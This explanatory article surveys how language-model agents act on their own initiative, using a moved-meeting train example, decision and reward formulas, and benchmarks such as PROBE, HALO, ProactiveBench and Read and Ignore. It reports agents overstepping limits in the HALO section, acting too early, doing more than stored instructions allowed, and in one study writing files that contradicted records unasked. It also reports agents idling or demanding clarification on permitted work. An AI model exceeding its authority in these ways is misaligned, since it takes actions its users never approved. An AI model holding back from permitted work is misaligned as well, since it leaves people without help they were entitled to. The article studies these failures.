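# Why language-model agents often fail to act on their own initiative, and how their timing and proactivity are measured

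## What acting on one's own initiative means for a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. Its tools may include a web browser, a calendar, an email account or a command line. Programmers use agents to write and test software, and other people use them to find information, make bookings and stay organised. Most agents start work when somebody gives them a task. Proactivity means acting on a need, problem or opportunity that nobody has asked the agent to address. It interests researchers because a proactive agent can do useful things that would otherwise be left undone, but can also interrupt people, spend their money or undo their work.

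### How an agent runs

The model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools and memory and controls when it runs. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, notes on permissions and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle can include hundreds of tool calls, and it ends when the model writes a message without a tool request, which returns control to the user. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same sequence for Claude Code, the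 company's coding agent.

The model does nothing between calls. Codex resends the conversation with each call, so the model works only with the text the harness supplies. The cycle of calls also needs a trigger to start it, which can be a request, an outside event such as an arriving email, or a scheduled check.

### The moved meeting

Suppose a user in Leeds has a meeting in London at 11:00 on Thursday and a ticket for a train that arrives at 10:30. An assistant agent can read the user's email and calendar and use the rail company's booking site. On Wednesday afternoon the organiser emails everyone to say that the meeting will now start at 9:30, but doesn't mention trains. An earlier train gets in at 9:05 and still has seats. Nobody asks the assistant to do anything.

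Computer scientists imagined this sort of help long before language models existed. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) opens with a digital assistant that sees an email accepting its user's conference paper and looks into travel arrangements without being asked. In a more recent example from *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an email suggests a meeting and the agent offers to schedule it. *ProEvent* (2026) is even closer to the train example, because it tests whether an agent can keep a user's timetable current by looking for information in chats. The train example is more complicated because the assistant can find the problem only by comparing the email with the ticket.

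### Reactive and proactive behaviour

Wooldridge and Jennings list four properties of an agent: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. They call an agent reactive if it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes in it, and pro-active if it can also "exhibit goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative".

The word "reactive" has since changed meaning. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses it for work that begins with a user request, as do most current writers. In the example of the moved meeting, an assistant that responds to the organiser's email is reactive in the 1995 sense, but a reactive agent in the current sense leaves the email alone until the user brings it up.

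Oh and colleagues define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour meant to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". They build on the 1995 account by adding anticipation, which they take from research on personal assistants. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, report a similar definition from organisational psychology, in which employees' proactive behaviour is self-initiated, future-oriented and taken without an explicit directive.

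Defining initiative as acting without a request still covers some odd cases. Wooldridge's later chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, describes a small program that watches an inbox and changes an icon when mail arrives. It acts without a request, but few people would say it has initiative. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by measuring proactivity against the instruction the agent already has. The agent must add something the instruction did not settle, such as a new subgoal, a search for information or the moment to act. It must also have been free to stay silent. Its choice must be based on what it believes about the user's aims, the situation and the consequences, and its objectives must include benefiting the user or a shared task. A reminder that the user set for eight o'clock does not meet these conditions, even though it goes off without a further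 request.

On this view, an agent acts on its own initiative when nobody asked for the particular thing it did, so the same act can count as initiative or as obedience. If the user had left a rule saying "whenever a meeting moves, book the nearest earlier train", booking the 9:05 arrival would be carrying out the rule. With no such rule, or with only a vague wish that the assistant look after travel, the same booking is proactive. The trigger does not determine whether an act is proactive, since Oh and colleagues allow the search for useful work to start from an ongoing request, an outside event or the agent's own review.

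### Autonomy, clarifying questions and goals of one's own

Autonomy here means the ability to carry out a given task without help. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, distinguish it from proactivity, which they define as deciding whether and when to act without a prompt. An agent told to "get me to London by 9:15" might compare trains, change the ticket, claim a refund and update the calendar without asking anything. It would show a lot of autonomy but no initiative, because the user spotted the problem. Another assistant might only write, unprompted, "your meeting now starts before your train arrives" and leave the rest to the user. This takes initiative but hardly any autonomy. Kaur and colleagues warn that more autonomy makes an agent more able to commit to a course of action but doesn't show that it was right to intervene.

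Researchers disagree about whether clarifying questions count as proactive. Bui and Evangelopoulos treat them as one of two branches of proactivity, alongside unprompted suggestions. Tang and colleagues count a question as proactive if the answer can change what the agent does next and no rule obliges the agent to ask. Lu and colleagues exclude work of this kind because the user must still make the first request. Their narrower definition is more useful for studying initiative, because an agent may be excellent at asking "from which station?" once somebody wants a ticket and still never connect the organiser's email with the train. A question can still be an unrequested intervention, as in "Your meeting has moved, shall I change the ticket?"

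An agent can also take the initiative without having goals of its own. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes agents that pursue their own objectives from agents that act for a principal, the person or organisation whose authority they carry. Ferreira calls the first kind "autonomous agency", which is confusing because it conflicts with the ordinary sense of autonomy. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is an example of this kind. The travel assistant acts for a principal, because the goal of reaching the meeting on time is the user's and the user can withdraw the assistant's authority at any point. Wooldridge makes a similar point about software in general, that an agent's initiative serves the objectives it was designed for.

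### Noticing, judging, timing and depth

To act well unasked, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, judge whether to act, choose when to act and choose how far to go. It can fail at any of these four tasks. Oh and colleagues divide the problem similarly, into whether to act, what to do, when to do it and how.

To **notice** the problem, the assistant must read the organiser's email, recall or look up the ticket, and work out that 10:30 is now too late. The email and the ticket are easy to find if it looks, but without a request, nothing indicates that they are related.

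An agent can notice everything and still misjudge whether to act. Ferreira imagines an assistant that picks up three things almost at once: an urgent warning from the user's workplace, a string of texts from relatives about an event at the children's school, and a sign that the user has been sitting still for too long. The work warning should come first, but if the texts said that a child was on the way to hospital, they should come first instead. Ferreira calls the decision about whether, when and how to act the "activation problem".

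Bui and Evangelopoulos express the judgement as a formula, which they draw from Eric Horvitz's 1999 work on software that shares the initiative with its user:

a* = the action a with the highest value of E[U(o)] − Cost(s, a)

Here o is the outcome of action a, U(o) is how useful that outcome is to the user, E is the average over the outcomes that might follow, and Cost(s, a) is the penalty for interrupting the user in the present state s. The assistant can notify, ask, draft something or stay silent. Suppose, for illustration, that arriving on time is worth 100 points and that there is a 30 per cent chance the user will overlook the clash without a message. A message is then worth 30 points on average before the penalty. If the user is giving a presentation and the penalty is 40, the message scores −10 and the assistant should stay silent, which scores zero. If the user is only reading and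 the penalty is 10, the message scores 20 and the assistant should send it.

**Choosing the moment.** An agent that stays silent now can still speak later, a point that is central to Tang and colleagues' account but is left out when silence is scored at zero. Suppose the reading user will take a break in half an hour, when an interruption would subtract only 2 points. The assistant should then wait, because waiting is worth 28 points and speaking at once is worth 20. But if there is a one-in-three chance that the earlier train sells out first, waiting is worth only 18 (two thirds of 30, minus 2), and the assistant should speak now. Choosing the moment is hard mainly because the assistant has to estimate chances like these.

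An action's opportunity window is the period when it is neither too early nor too late to be useful. For the moved meeting, the window opens when the organiser confirms the new time, because rebooking on a proposal would be premature, and closes when the earlier train fills up or leaves. A warning at eight o'clock on Thursday morning, when the user is already on the platform for the later train, would be accurate but too late to help. Oh and colleagues also distinguish between when an agent does the work and when it presents the result. For example, the assistant could compare trains at once and hold the answer until the break.

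Oh and colleagues name three levels of intervention depth, which describe how far an agent goes when it helps. It can *prepare* by gathering material without showing it yet, *suggest* by presenting its help for review, or *execute* by acting without further confirmation. The assistant could save the details of the earlier train, offer to change the ticket, or change it. The right level depends on the task and the person. In their example, a developer may let an agent edit test code freely but insist on reviewing changes to the application itself. Their simulated test environment, Proactivity-Gym, scores depth separately for this reason.

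Permission should be considered separately from usefulness. Tang and colleagues argue that an expected benefit, however large, must never substitute for missing authorisation. If the user has not authorised the assistant to spend money, it may not change the ticket, however likely the user is to be grateful, but it may still ask for permission. Kaur and colleagues take a related idea from research on employees, which places useful initiative in a zone between fixed duties and overreach, where a person has discretion and mistakes can be corrected. Saving a search falls well within that zone, but buying a non-refundable ticket may fall outside it.

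### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Whenever an agent could act, it either acts or stays silent, and action is either needed or not. That gives four outcomes. Lu and colleagues use all four in *ProactiveBench*, their test of proactive assistance, under the names Correct-Detection, False-Detection, Missed-Needed and Non-Response. In plainer words, and with invented counts for an assistant that goes through 200 emails in a month:

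| | Action needed | No action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | Correct intervention: 15 | False alarm: 15 |
| Agent stays silent | Missed opportunity: 5 | Correct silence: 165 |

Precision is the share of the agent's interventions that were right: 15 out of 30, or 50 per cent. Recall is the share of real needs that the agent met: 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. An agent can push recall up by speaking at every chance, and it can often push precision up by speaking only when the case is obvious, so researchers combine the two in the F1 score:

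F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. An assistant that intervened on all 200 emails would have perfect recall, a precision of 10 per cent and an F1 of only 0.18.

The false-alarm rate is the share of cases needing no action in which the agent acted anyway. For the assistant above, it is 15 out of 180, or about 8 per cent. Lu and colleagues use "False-Alarm" for a different figure, the share of interventions that were wrong (one minus precision), which would be 50 per cent for the same assistant. False-alarm figures from different studies should therefore be compared only after checking what each one divides by.

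Tang and colleagues warn that accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is misleading because real needs are rare in most streams of events. The assistant made 180 correct decisions out of 200, so its accuracy is 90 per cent, but an assistant that never did anything would score the same. The false-alarm rate is also misleading, though less so. If the assistant rightly ignores a thousand more newsletters, the rate falls to about 1 per cent, although the user is still interrupted 15 times. Tang and colleagues therefore also recommend counting false interventions per hour of observation. Over 150 hours, the assistant's 15 false alarms come to one every ten hours, with or without the newsletters.

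The table leaves out cases where the user needs help but the agent offers the wrong help. Suppose the assistant spots the clash and offers to book a taxi from the station, which would save five minutes when the user needs to save an hour. Under the formulas of Lu and colleagues, any proposal that the user rejects counts as a false positive, so rejecting the taxi counts the same as rejecting an offer made when no help was needed. Low precision can therefore mean that an agent speaks too often, or that it speaks at the right moments but offers the wrong thing.

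### Reward, sparse reward and credit assignment

Counts like these measure an agent's behaviour after the fact. To change that behaviour, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes behaviour that earns a high score, or reward, more likely. Tang and colleagues propose a reward for each step of proactive work, which adds the benefit to the task and any longer-term benefit the user would endorse, then subtracts penalties for interruptions, questions, mistaken actions and lost privacy. Training usually aims to maximise the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ at 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps later counts for about 37 per cent of its original value. How much a delay of a given time reduces a reward therefore depends on the length of a step, which might be a second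 or a day.

A sparse reward is zero at almost every step and usually comes only at the end of a task. In a practice version of the moved meeting, one complete attempt, called a rollout, might have the assistant read forty emails, open the calendar a dozen times, look up two trains and send one message. A sparse reward would be zero for all of those steps, then 1 if the simulated user is in the room at 9:30 and 0 otherwise. A dense reward would give smaller scores along the way, perhaps one for opening the organiser's email and another for checking the ticket.

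Credit assignment means working out which earlier action deserves the credit or blame for a later result. If the simulated user arrives on time and the reward is 1, comparing the email with the ticket probably led to that result. But if the assistant also opened the calendar eleven more times than it needed to, a method that credits every step equally will encourage those unnecessary steps too. If the user arrives late because the earlier train sold out, the mistake may have been reading the email too slowly or holding the message back until the break. The reward is 0 in both cases, so it doesn't identify the mistake.

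## Do agents act too little or too much?

Most assistants wait for a request, but experiments show that language models can act too much as well as too little. When researchers hide a problem in an office worker's files, models usually fail to find and fix it. But when researchers activate a model and ask whether it should help, most models act too early or do more than they should. Some models make both errors on the same test.

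### Problems that nobody points out

In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues introduced PROBE, a benchmark of 1,000 cases in which an office worker has a problem hidden somewhere in their files. Each case includes a description of the worker, about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents, and about 25 possible actions, only one of which solves the problem. In one case, whose details are spread across multiple documents, a corporate finance manager needs data for a review on Monday. The supplier has sent it in the wrong file format, and for three days the IT department has ignored a request to convert it.

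The model has to search for the relevant documents, identify the problem, and resolve it by choosing an action and filling in the details, such as the recipient of an email. Pasternak and colleagues score the search by F1. They score the other two stages with a model judge, a language model that grades another model's work. The judge gives 1 point for a fully correct answer, half a point for an answer with minor gaps, and 0 otherwise.

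| Model | Search (F1) | Identify | Resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Pasternak and colleagues report that GPT-5 achieved the top end-to-end score, 40 per cent. This average includes half points, so GPT-5 may have fully solved fewer than 40 per cent of the cases.

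The trouble starts with finding information, where GPT-5 found only 59 per cent of the relevant documents. When the leading models misidentified the problem, they got its root cause wrong in 74 per cent of cases on average. Choosing an action was easier. When a model understood the problem but failed to resolve it, only about a tenth of the errors came from choosing the wrong action. More often, the model chose the right action but left out an essential detail.

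The models in the table received all the documents at once, an advantage that a working assistant may lack. Pasternak and colleagues also tried three agent designs that had to find documents with search tools, which is hard to do before knowing what the problem is. These agents scored between 0.05 and 0.11 on the final stage, even though they ran on GPT-5-mini, which did about as well as GPT-5 when it could read everything.

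Three people with degrees in mathematics or computer science scored 0.71 on identification and 0.67 on resolution, but they worked from shortened cases of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) with the irrelevant documents removed. The full cases average about 108,000 tokens, so the human scores aren't directly comparable with the models' scores. The human scores suggest that most of the difficulty comes from the volume of material. Scores also depend on which model wrote the fictional documents. In a side experiment, GPT-5 succeeded in 52 per cent of cases written by GPT-4.1 and 26 per cent of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.

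PROBE's scores are weaker evidence about initiative than they appear. Every case contains a problem, and the model must name it and choose an action, so it never has to decide whether to act and can't earn credit for correctly staying silent. A low score shows that a model is bad at finding and fixing unstated problems, not that it is unwilling to step in. Pasternak and colleagues list the question of when to act as unsolved.

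Nobody appears to have published PROBE scores for the stronger models of 2026. The closest newer evidence comes from *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), a test of conversation that is separate from the similarly named ProactiveBench. *ProactBench* generated 198 conversations and marked 624 turns at which a good reply would go beyond what the user had asked for. In one conversation, a user who has been preparing an event installation says that the paperwork is final and that they will load the car after work tomorrow. One model wishes the user a safe drive, while another suggests packing the car in reverse order so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first.

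The models get no hint that their initiative is being tested. They do fairly well early in a conversation, when the user has just revealed a telling detail, and much worse once the user signals that the task is done. At this last stage, the best of the 16 models, GPT-5.5, passed 37.2 per cent of cases, and 14 models passed fewer than 20 per cent. Qwen3.5-397B, which led on the early turns with 72.9 per cent, fell to 17.0 per cent.

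Lack of ability doesn't seem to explain the drop. Scores on six standard benchmarks correlate strongly with scores on the early and middle turns (0.80 and 0.86 on average), but less with scores on the final turns (0.51). Harfi and colleagues think models differ in their habits at that point as well as in their capability. They also showed a model the marking criteria for the final turns and asked people to compare its replies with its usual ones. Leaving out ties, the raters preferred the more forthcoming replies in 80 per cent of 144 comparisons.

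This is better evidence than PROBE that models do too little, because the models could have offered more and users would have liked it. But it tests a mild form of initiative, since the model is already replying to the user and adding a useful tip interrupts nobody. Every marked turn has something worth adding, so the test can't measure how often the models would volunteer advice that nobody wants.

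### Too early and too far

In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents can make both kinds of error. The benchmark has 400 scenarios, eight for each of 50 fictional people with simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts and wallet apps. Each scenario has four to six events. The researchers stop it after one of them, show the agent everything that has happened so far and ask it to decide whether to keep watching, look something up or help. The agent can search databases and files any number of times before choosing one action or none. Every scenario includes a moment when it is too early to help and a later one when it is too late.

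Twenty human annotators judged 8,000 responses, 800 from each of ten models, with one annotator per response. They accepted a response if it gave useful help at a suitable time and within the agent's authority, or if the agent rightly stayed silent. The share of acceptable responses ranged from 30.38 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B to 72.88 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The annotators rejected 3,575 responses, of which 2,188 (61.20 per cent) were premature, excessive or both. Acting too early was almost three times as common as acting too late, and doing too much was about twice as common as doing too little. The share of rejections that were premature or excessive ranged from 44 to 80 per cent across models and exceeded half in six of the ten.

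An action can be excessive because of a single detail. In one scenario, stored instructions allow the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent only those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected its message as excessive.

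Agents in HALO also did too little, often by sending unhelpful reminders. Among well-timed reminders and similar alerts that still failed, annotators judged 53 per cent insufficient. But among well-timed actions that agents carried out themselves and annotators rejected, 76 per cent were excessive. In a household scenario, GPT-OSS-20B suggested freeing a stuck panel but gave no usable contact for a repair service. At the same point, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed on the instruction not to pry the panel and explained how to get somebody sent out.

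### Why an agent that never stays silent has no inaction errors

In HALO, only 218 of the 8,000 responses (2.7 per cent) were cases of inaction, meaning that the model stayed silent when help was warranted. Six of the ten models had rates below 1 per cent. These low rates are less reassuring than they look because, as Pei and colleagues point out, a model can make this error only when it stays silent, and most of the models hardly ever did.

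Qwen3.8-27B stayed silent in 3 of its 800 responses, so its inaction rate could not have exceeded 0.4 per cent. The actual rate was zero, yet annotators rejected almost half of its responses. The share of an agent's silences that were wrong is a fairer measure of its judgement. The third column below gives this share, calculated by dividing inaction by silence.

| Model | Silent (% of responses) | Inaction (% of responses) | Silences that were wrong (%) | Acceptable (% of responses) |
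|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1 | 7.4 | 24 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8 | 6.8 | 21 | 69.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 24 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.6 | 9.6 | 47 | 41.5 |

The two best models have some of the highest inaction rates, and they were usually right to stay silent. Across all ten models, annotators rejected 26 per cent of silences and 47 per cent of interventions. This doesn't prove the agents should have stayed silent more often, since they may have chosen silence mainly in the easier cases.

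A model that intervenes more often than another can have higher or lower acceptability. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash at the 623 moments where both had responses, and its acceptability was 15 points lower. It gained 6 points from additional good interventions but lost 21 by speaking when silence was right. Qwen3.8-27B intervened 27 points more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B at 201 shared moments, and its acceptability was 14 points higher. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of intervening more often.

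HALO's balance of errors is not an estimate for everyday use. Pei and colleagues designed the scenarios to contain a need and placed both early and late moments in each, whereas most of what arrives in a real inbox doesn't call for help. Their prompt also introduces the model as a "proactive personal Agent", which may encourage it to act. But in the same prompt they also instruct it to intervene only when that is useful now, and most models still intervened too soon.

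### Missed needs and unwanted offers on one test

In ProactiveBench, a test by Lu and colleagues, a model watches a stream of computer activity and may propose a task or stay silent. Some models propose tasks almost constantly, while others miss many needs. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 14 models without any special help, five of which appear below. The last column is estimated from each model's published precision, recall and accuracy.

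| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Events at which it spoke (%, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15 | 99 | 95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59 | 98 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66 | 86 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 71 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43 | 52 | 43 |

Qwen3-8B looks like an extreme case of an agent that acts too much. Its recall is 99 per cent, but the judge rejected 85 per cent of its suggestions. High recall is easy to get on this benchmark, which counts a need as missed only if the model stays silent. Qwen3-8B almost always spoke up when somebody needed help, but its recall doesn't measure whether that help was any good.

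Its low precision is mostly due to the content of its suggestions. In the benchmark's annotations, silence was the only acceptable response to about 14 per cent of events, so bad timing alone can't account for a rejection rate of 85 per cent. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this. They gave Qwen3-8B a new prompt and a list of the files and other items most relevant to the user's activity, chosen by a small separate program. Its F1 rose from 26 to 69 per cent, even though they called it at every event and gave it no help in deciding when to speak.

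A model that speaks less often doesn't necessarily make better suggestions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed silent in nearly half of the cases where it should have offered help, and the judge rejected 57 per cent of the suggestions it did make. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed fewer needs, but half of its suggestions failed. Making these two models speak more readily would raise their recall but probably lower their precision, which is already poor, so that change alone is unlikely to fix both problems.

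Among the 14 models, acting too much was more common than acting too little. Ten models had a recall above 90 per cent. The judge rejected more than half of the suggestions from ten models, though not exactly the same ten. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best balance, but about a third of its suggestions still failed.

An agent can also make many proposals and still anticipate few of the user's needs. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) tested an assistant running on GPT-4o, an older model, that followed the decision procedure of Lu and colleagues. The assistant proposed a task on 1,173 of 1,685 turns (70 per cent) but anticipated only 32 of the 1,572 needs that the benchmark classed as predictable, even though its prompt contained all the relevant facts at every turn. The developers of a rival system ran this test and adapted the procedure themselves, and their own system anticipated 703 of the needs.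 The assistant's low score may partly reflect that adaptation, but it made proposals too often for silence to be the explanation.

### Agents with no task

The tests described so far give the model a specific decision or message. Other researchers have given agents no task and observed what they do.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the harness called the agent again and gave it the notes it had just written to itself. The agent's only tools let it store memories and send messages to a human operator. It had no task, and the prompt told it to do what it wanted.

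In seven of the 18 runs, including all three runs each of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agent set up a project and worked on it over several cycles. One o3 agent worked on ant colony optimisation, which searches for good routes by imitating the scent trails of ants. It came up with the idea of "negative pheromones" that mark routes to avoid, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a simulation. It couldn't run the program, so it traced through the code by reasoning and found four bugs. In the other 11 runs, the agents either tested hypotheses about their own behaviour or philosophised about their nature. The Claude Opus 4.1 agents philosophised in all three of their runs.

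Some agents do start projects when nobody gives them a task. But the prompt had told these agents that they "must proactively choose what to explore", so they were instructed to do something. They also had nobody to help, so the ant project is self-directed but not clearly proactive. An agent that can invent a research topic might still overlook the email about the moved meeting.

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave agents the same kind of freedom in a workspace containing realistic work. They created files for four public services: a city dividing up a budget, a hospital planning ward cover, a college assembling its course catalogue and a local authority monitoring waterways. The files contained reviews awaiting a decision, gaps in the data and unfair allocations that an agent could find only by comparing documents. The team the agent worked for had authority over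 all of these problems. Nothing arrived from outside during a run, so the agent had to start any work on its own initiative.

Ten models worked for up to 50 turns per run. In the open-ended runs, the prompt was "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." or "You have no assigned task." The agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of these runs. In 80.3 per cent, they wrote no file and ran out of turns or time. Across the whole experiment, agents spent more than a quarter of all turns rereading files.

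When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, the same models produced a file or other piece of work in 86.0 per cent of runs, compared with 18.7 per cent of open-ended runs. But they worked carelessly, reading the records in only half of the runs with a task.

A failure to notice problems can't explain most of the idleness either. In the open-ended runs of the nine models that Kozachek and Srivastava could later retest, the agents mentioned at least one outstanding problem 72 per cent of the time but worked on one only 4.3 per cent of the time. In PROBE, by contrast, models usually failed because they had trouble working out what was wrong.

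In 32.4 per cent of open-ended runs, the agents said they needed an instruction or clarification, compared with 1.2 per cent in an earlier experiment with an almost empty workspace. They seem to have been more hesitant when the workspace contained records that somebody might care about. In 0.8 per cent of runs, they said the files should stay as they were. In about half of the runs, the agent wrote nothing and gave neither reason.

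Scheduled wake-ups don't necessarily produce action. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source platform that wakes agents at regular intervals. When the interval was set to five minutes early on, one agent woke dozens of times a night and went straight back to sleep, which used up most of its daily budget. The researchers also removed or reversed OpenClaw defaults that encouraged agents to stay silent unless addressed, and they report that the agents later became more spontaneous. But they added tools and changed the software during the study too, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

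### Does being woken explain the difference?

Agents may seem to act both too little and too much because they stay idle when nothing prompts them, but tend to say something when a test prompts them to decide whether to act.

The first part is true of any assistant whose harness runs only on request. But that is a property of the software, and we can't infer from it what the model would do if it were called. None of these experiments measures that kind of silence, because they all call the model in some way.

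HALO fits the second part well. It prompts agents to decide whether to help, and they intervened in nearly 90 per cent of their responses. Most of the ProactiveBench results fit too, as does the GPT-4o assistant that made proposals on 70 per cent of turns. But the tendency is far from universal. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed silent in almost a third of their HALO responses, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed silent at more than half of the events on ProactiveBench, even though it was invited to speak at every one.

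*Read and Ignore* is harder to fit with this reconciliation, because most of its agents did nothing useful even though the harness called them repeatedly. Kozachek and Srivastava also tried a prompt that comes close to asking whether to act: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." The nine retested models worked on an outstanding problem in 3.1 per cent of these runs, slightly less often than before. Szeider's agents don't fit well for the opposite reason, since some of them began projects although nobody had asked whether anything needed doing.

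It is easier to defend the narrower claim that agents may be readier to act when the prompt forces them to make a decision than when it only allows them to. In HALO, the agent has to finish by choosing an action from a list or explicitly choosing none. In *Read and Ignore*, it can keep reading until its turns run out without ever deciding. In *ProactBench*, a polite goodbye is an ordinary reply to a user who has said the work is finished, and nothing in the conversation prompts the model to consider whether the user needs anything else. This would explain why agents look too eager in HALO and too passive in the other two tests.

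That explanation is still a guess, because the tests also used different models. HALO tested some of the strongest models of late 2026, while *Read and Ignore* tested mostly small models and models from 2025. A proper test would run the same recent models on the same files and change only whether the prompt requires a decision.

The choice of model appears to matter a great deal. Kozachek and Srivastava used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the prompt about seeing what needed doing, because Claude Sonnet 4 was no longer available. Sonnet 4.5 worked on an outstanding problem in 87 per cent of its runs, while the other nine models did almost nothing under the same prompt. In 35 per cent of its runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records, which none of the others did. If other recent models behave the same way, the idleness reported in *Read and Ignore* may already be out of date, and a public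 service that uses such an agent would have more reason to worry about wrong figures in the reports it writes unasked.

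## Request-and-reply design and training as a cause

The simplest explanation for an agent that never acts on its own initiative is that no software calls the model without a request. A language model computes only when software calls it, and most harnesses do so when a user sends a message. Most of the training that turns a model into an assistant also pairs a request with a reply. If all of this is true, an assistant can answer every request well and still do nothing between requests.

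### Why a request comes first

If nothing triggers the assistant when the organiser's email about the moved meeting arrives, a more capable model in the same harness would miss the email too.

Developers choose to make an agent wait for the user when they build its harness. OpenAI still made this choice in 2025 with ChatGPT Agent. In *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Sequoia Capital's interview with the team behind the product, Isa Fulford said that "every agent task is initiated by the user" and that future agents should do things without being asked.

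This choice leaves the user to think of the request. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, a commentary on the newest assistants, argues that people who can ask for anything may feel overwhelmed and ask for nothing. The train example is even harder for the user, who must notice the clash before they can ask for an earlier train.

A developer can have the model think of a task but still require the user to request it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a Codex feature that predicts the user's next message and puts it in the message box. The user presses Tab to accept the suggestion and must then send it.

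The effect of training is harder to establish. Developers usually fine-tune a model on examples that pair a prompt with a good reply, then have people or other models choose between two replies to the same prompt. Because every example contains a reply, the model gets little practice at staying silent or at acting on an event that nobody has mentioned. But developers rarely publish their training data, and many now also train models on long tasks with tools, so we can't tell how much this still affects current agents.

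The best support for this explanation comes from *Read and Ignore*, where agents produced work far more often when the prompt asked for a summary than when it gave them no task. The harness called the agents repeatedly in both cases, so the difference must come from how the models respond to a request. Liu and colleagues report figures that also suggest training matters. The released version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has an F1 of about 55 per cent on ProactiveBench, while a version that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned for proactive help reaches 66 per cent. But the fine-tuning examples come from the same benchmark, so part of the improvement may come from learning what the benchmark's judge accepts.

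Request-and-reply training could also make an agent too talkative. A model that has always had to reply may sit idle between requests but reply whenever a harness calls it, even if the call is only a check. That would fit the models that almost never stayed silent in HALO, but not Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5.5, which stayed silent much more often.

### Event triggers and scheduled checks

A harness can call the model without a user request in two ways. With an event trigger, another program notifies the harness that something has changed, and the harness puts the event and the user's standing instructions into a prompt. With a scheduled check, a timer replaces the notification. In both cases, the model receives text and replies to it, as it would if the user had written.

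OpenAI added event triggers for connected apps to ChatGPT on 29 September 2026. The user describes which updates to follow and what ChatGPT should do when one arrives, such as preparing a summary when new information appears in a channel. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists Slack channels and activity on GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) among the events that can start a task.

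Many of these automations are not proactive in the sense used here, because the user has already decided what should happen. The user doesn't have to ask at the right moment, but still has to think of the task in advance. An instruction like "summarise new messages in this channel" leaves the agent little to decide. "Tell me if anything affects my travel" leaves much more to the agent's judgement, and would cover the moved meeting even though the user never anticipated it.

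Event triggers also miss changes that produce no notification. The organiser's email can trigger the assistant, but the rail company may send nothing when the earlier train is about to sell out, and a colleague's failure to answer a message generates no event. The harness has to check on a schedule to catch such cases.

### The cost of checking

Frequent checks are expensive because the model has to read its input before deciding whether to act, and the operator pays for that even if the assistant stays silent. Liu and colleagues point to a desktop demo, released with the work of Lu and colleagues, that checks every 15 seconds by default, or 240 times an hour. Each check processes the user's activity history.

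Over the 150 hours of observation in the earlier email example, an assistant on this schedule would make 36,000 checks, or 1,800 for each of the 20 real needs. If each check reads 3,000 tokens (an invented but modest figure), the total is 108 million tokens, most of them used in deciding to stay silent.

Checking less often saves work, but the agent then reacts more slowly. If events arrive at random and the harness checks every T minutes, an event waits T/2 minutes on average before the model sees it. An hourly schedule needs only 150 checks over the same period, but the organiser's email would wait half an hour on average and could wait a full hour. That delay is fine if the earlier train has plenty of seats, but if only two are left, they could sell out before the agent reacts.

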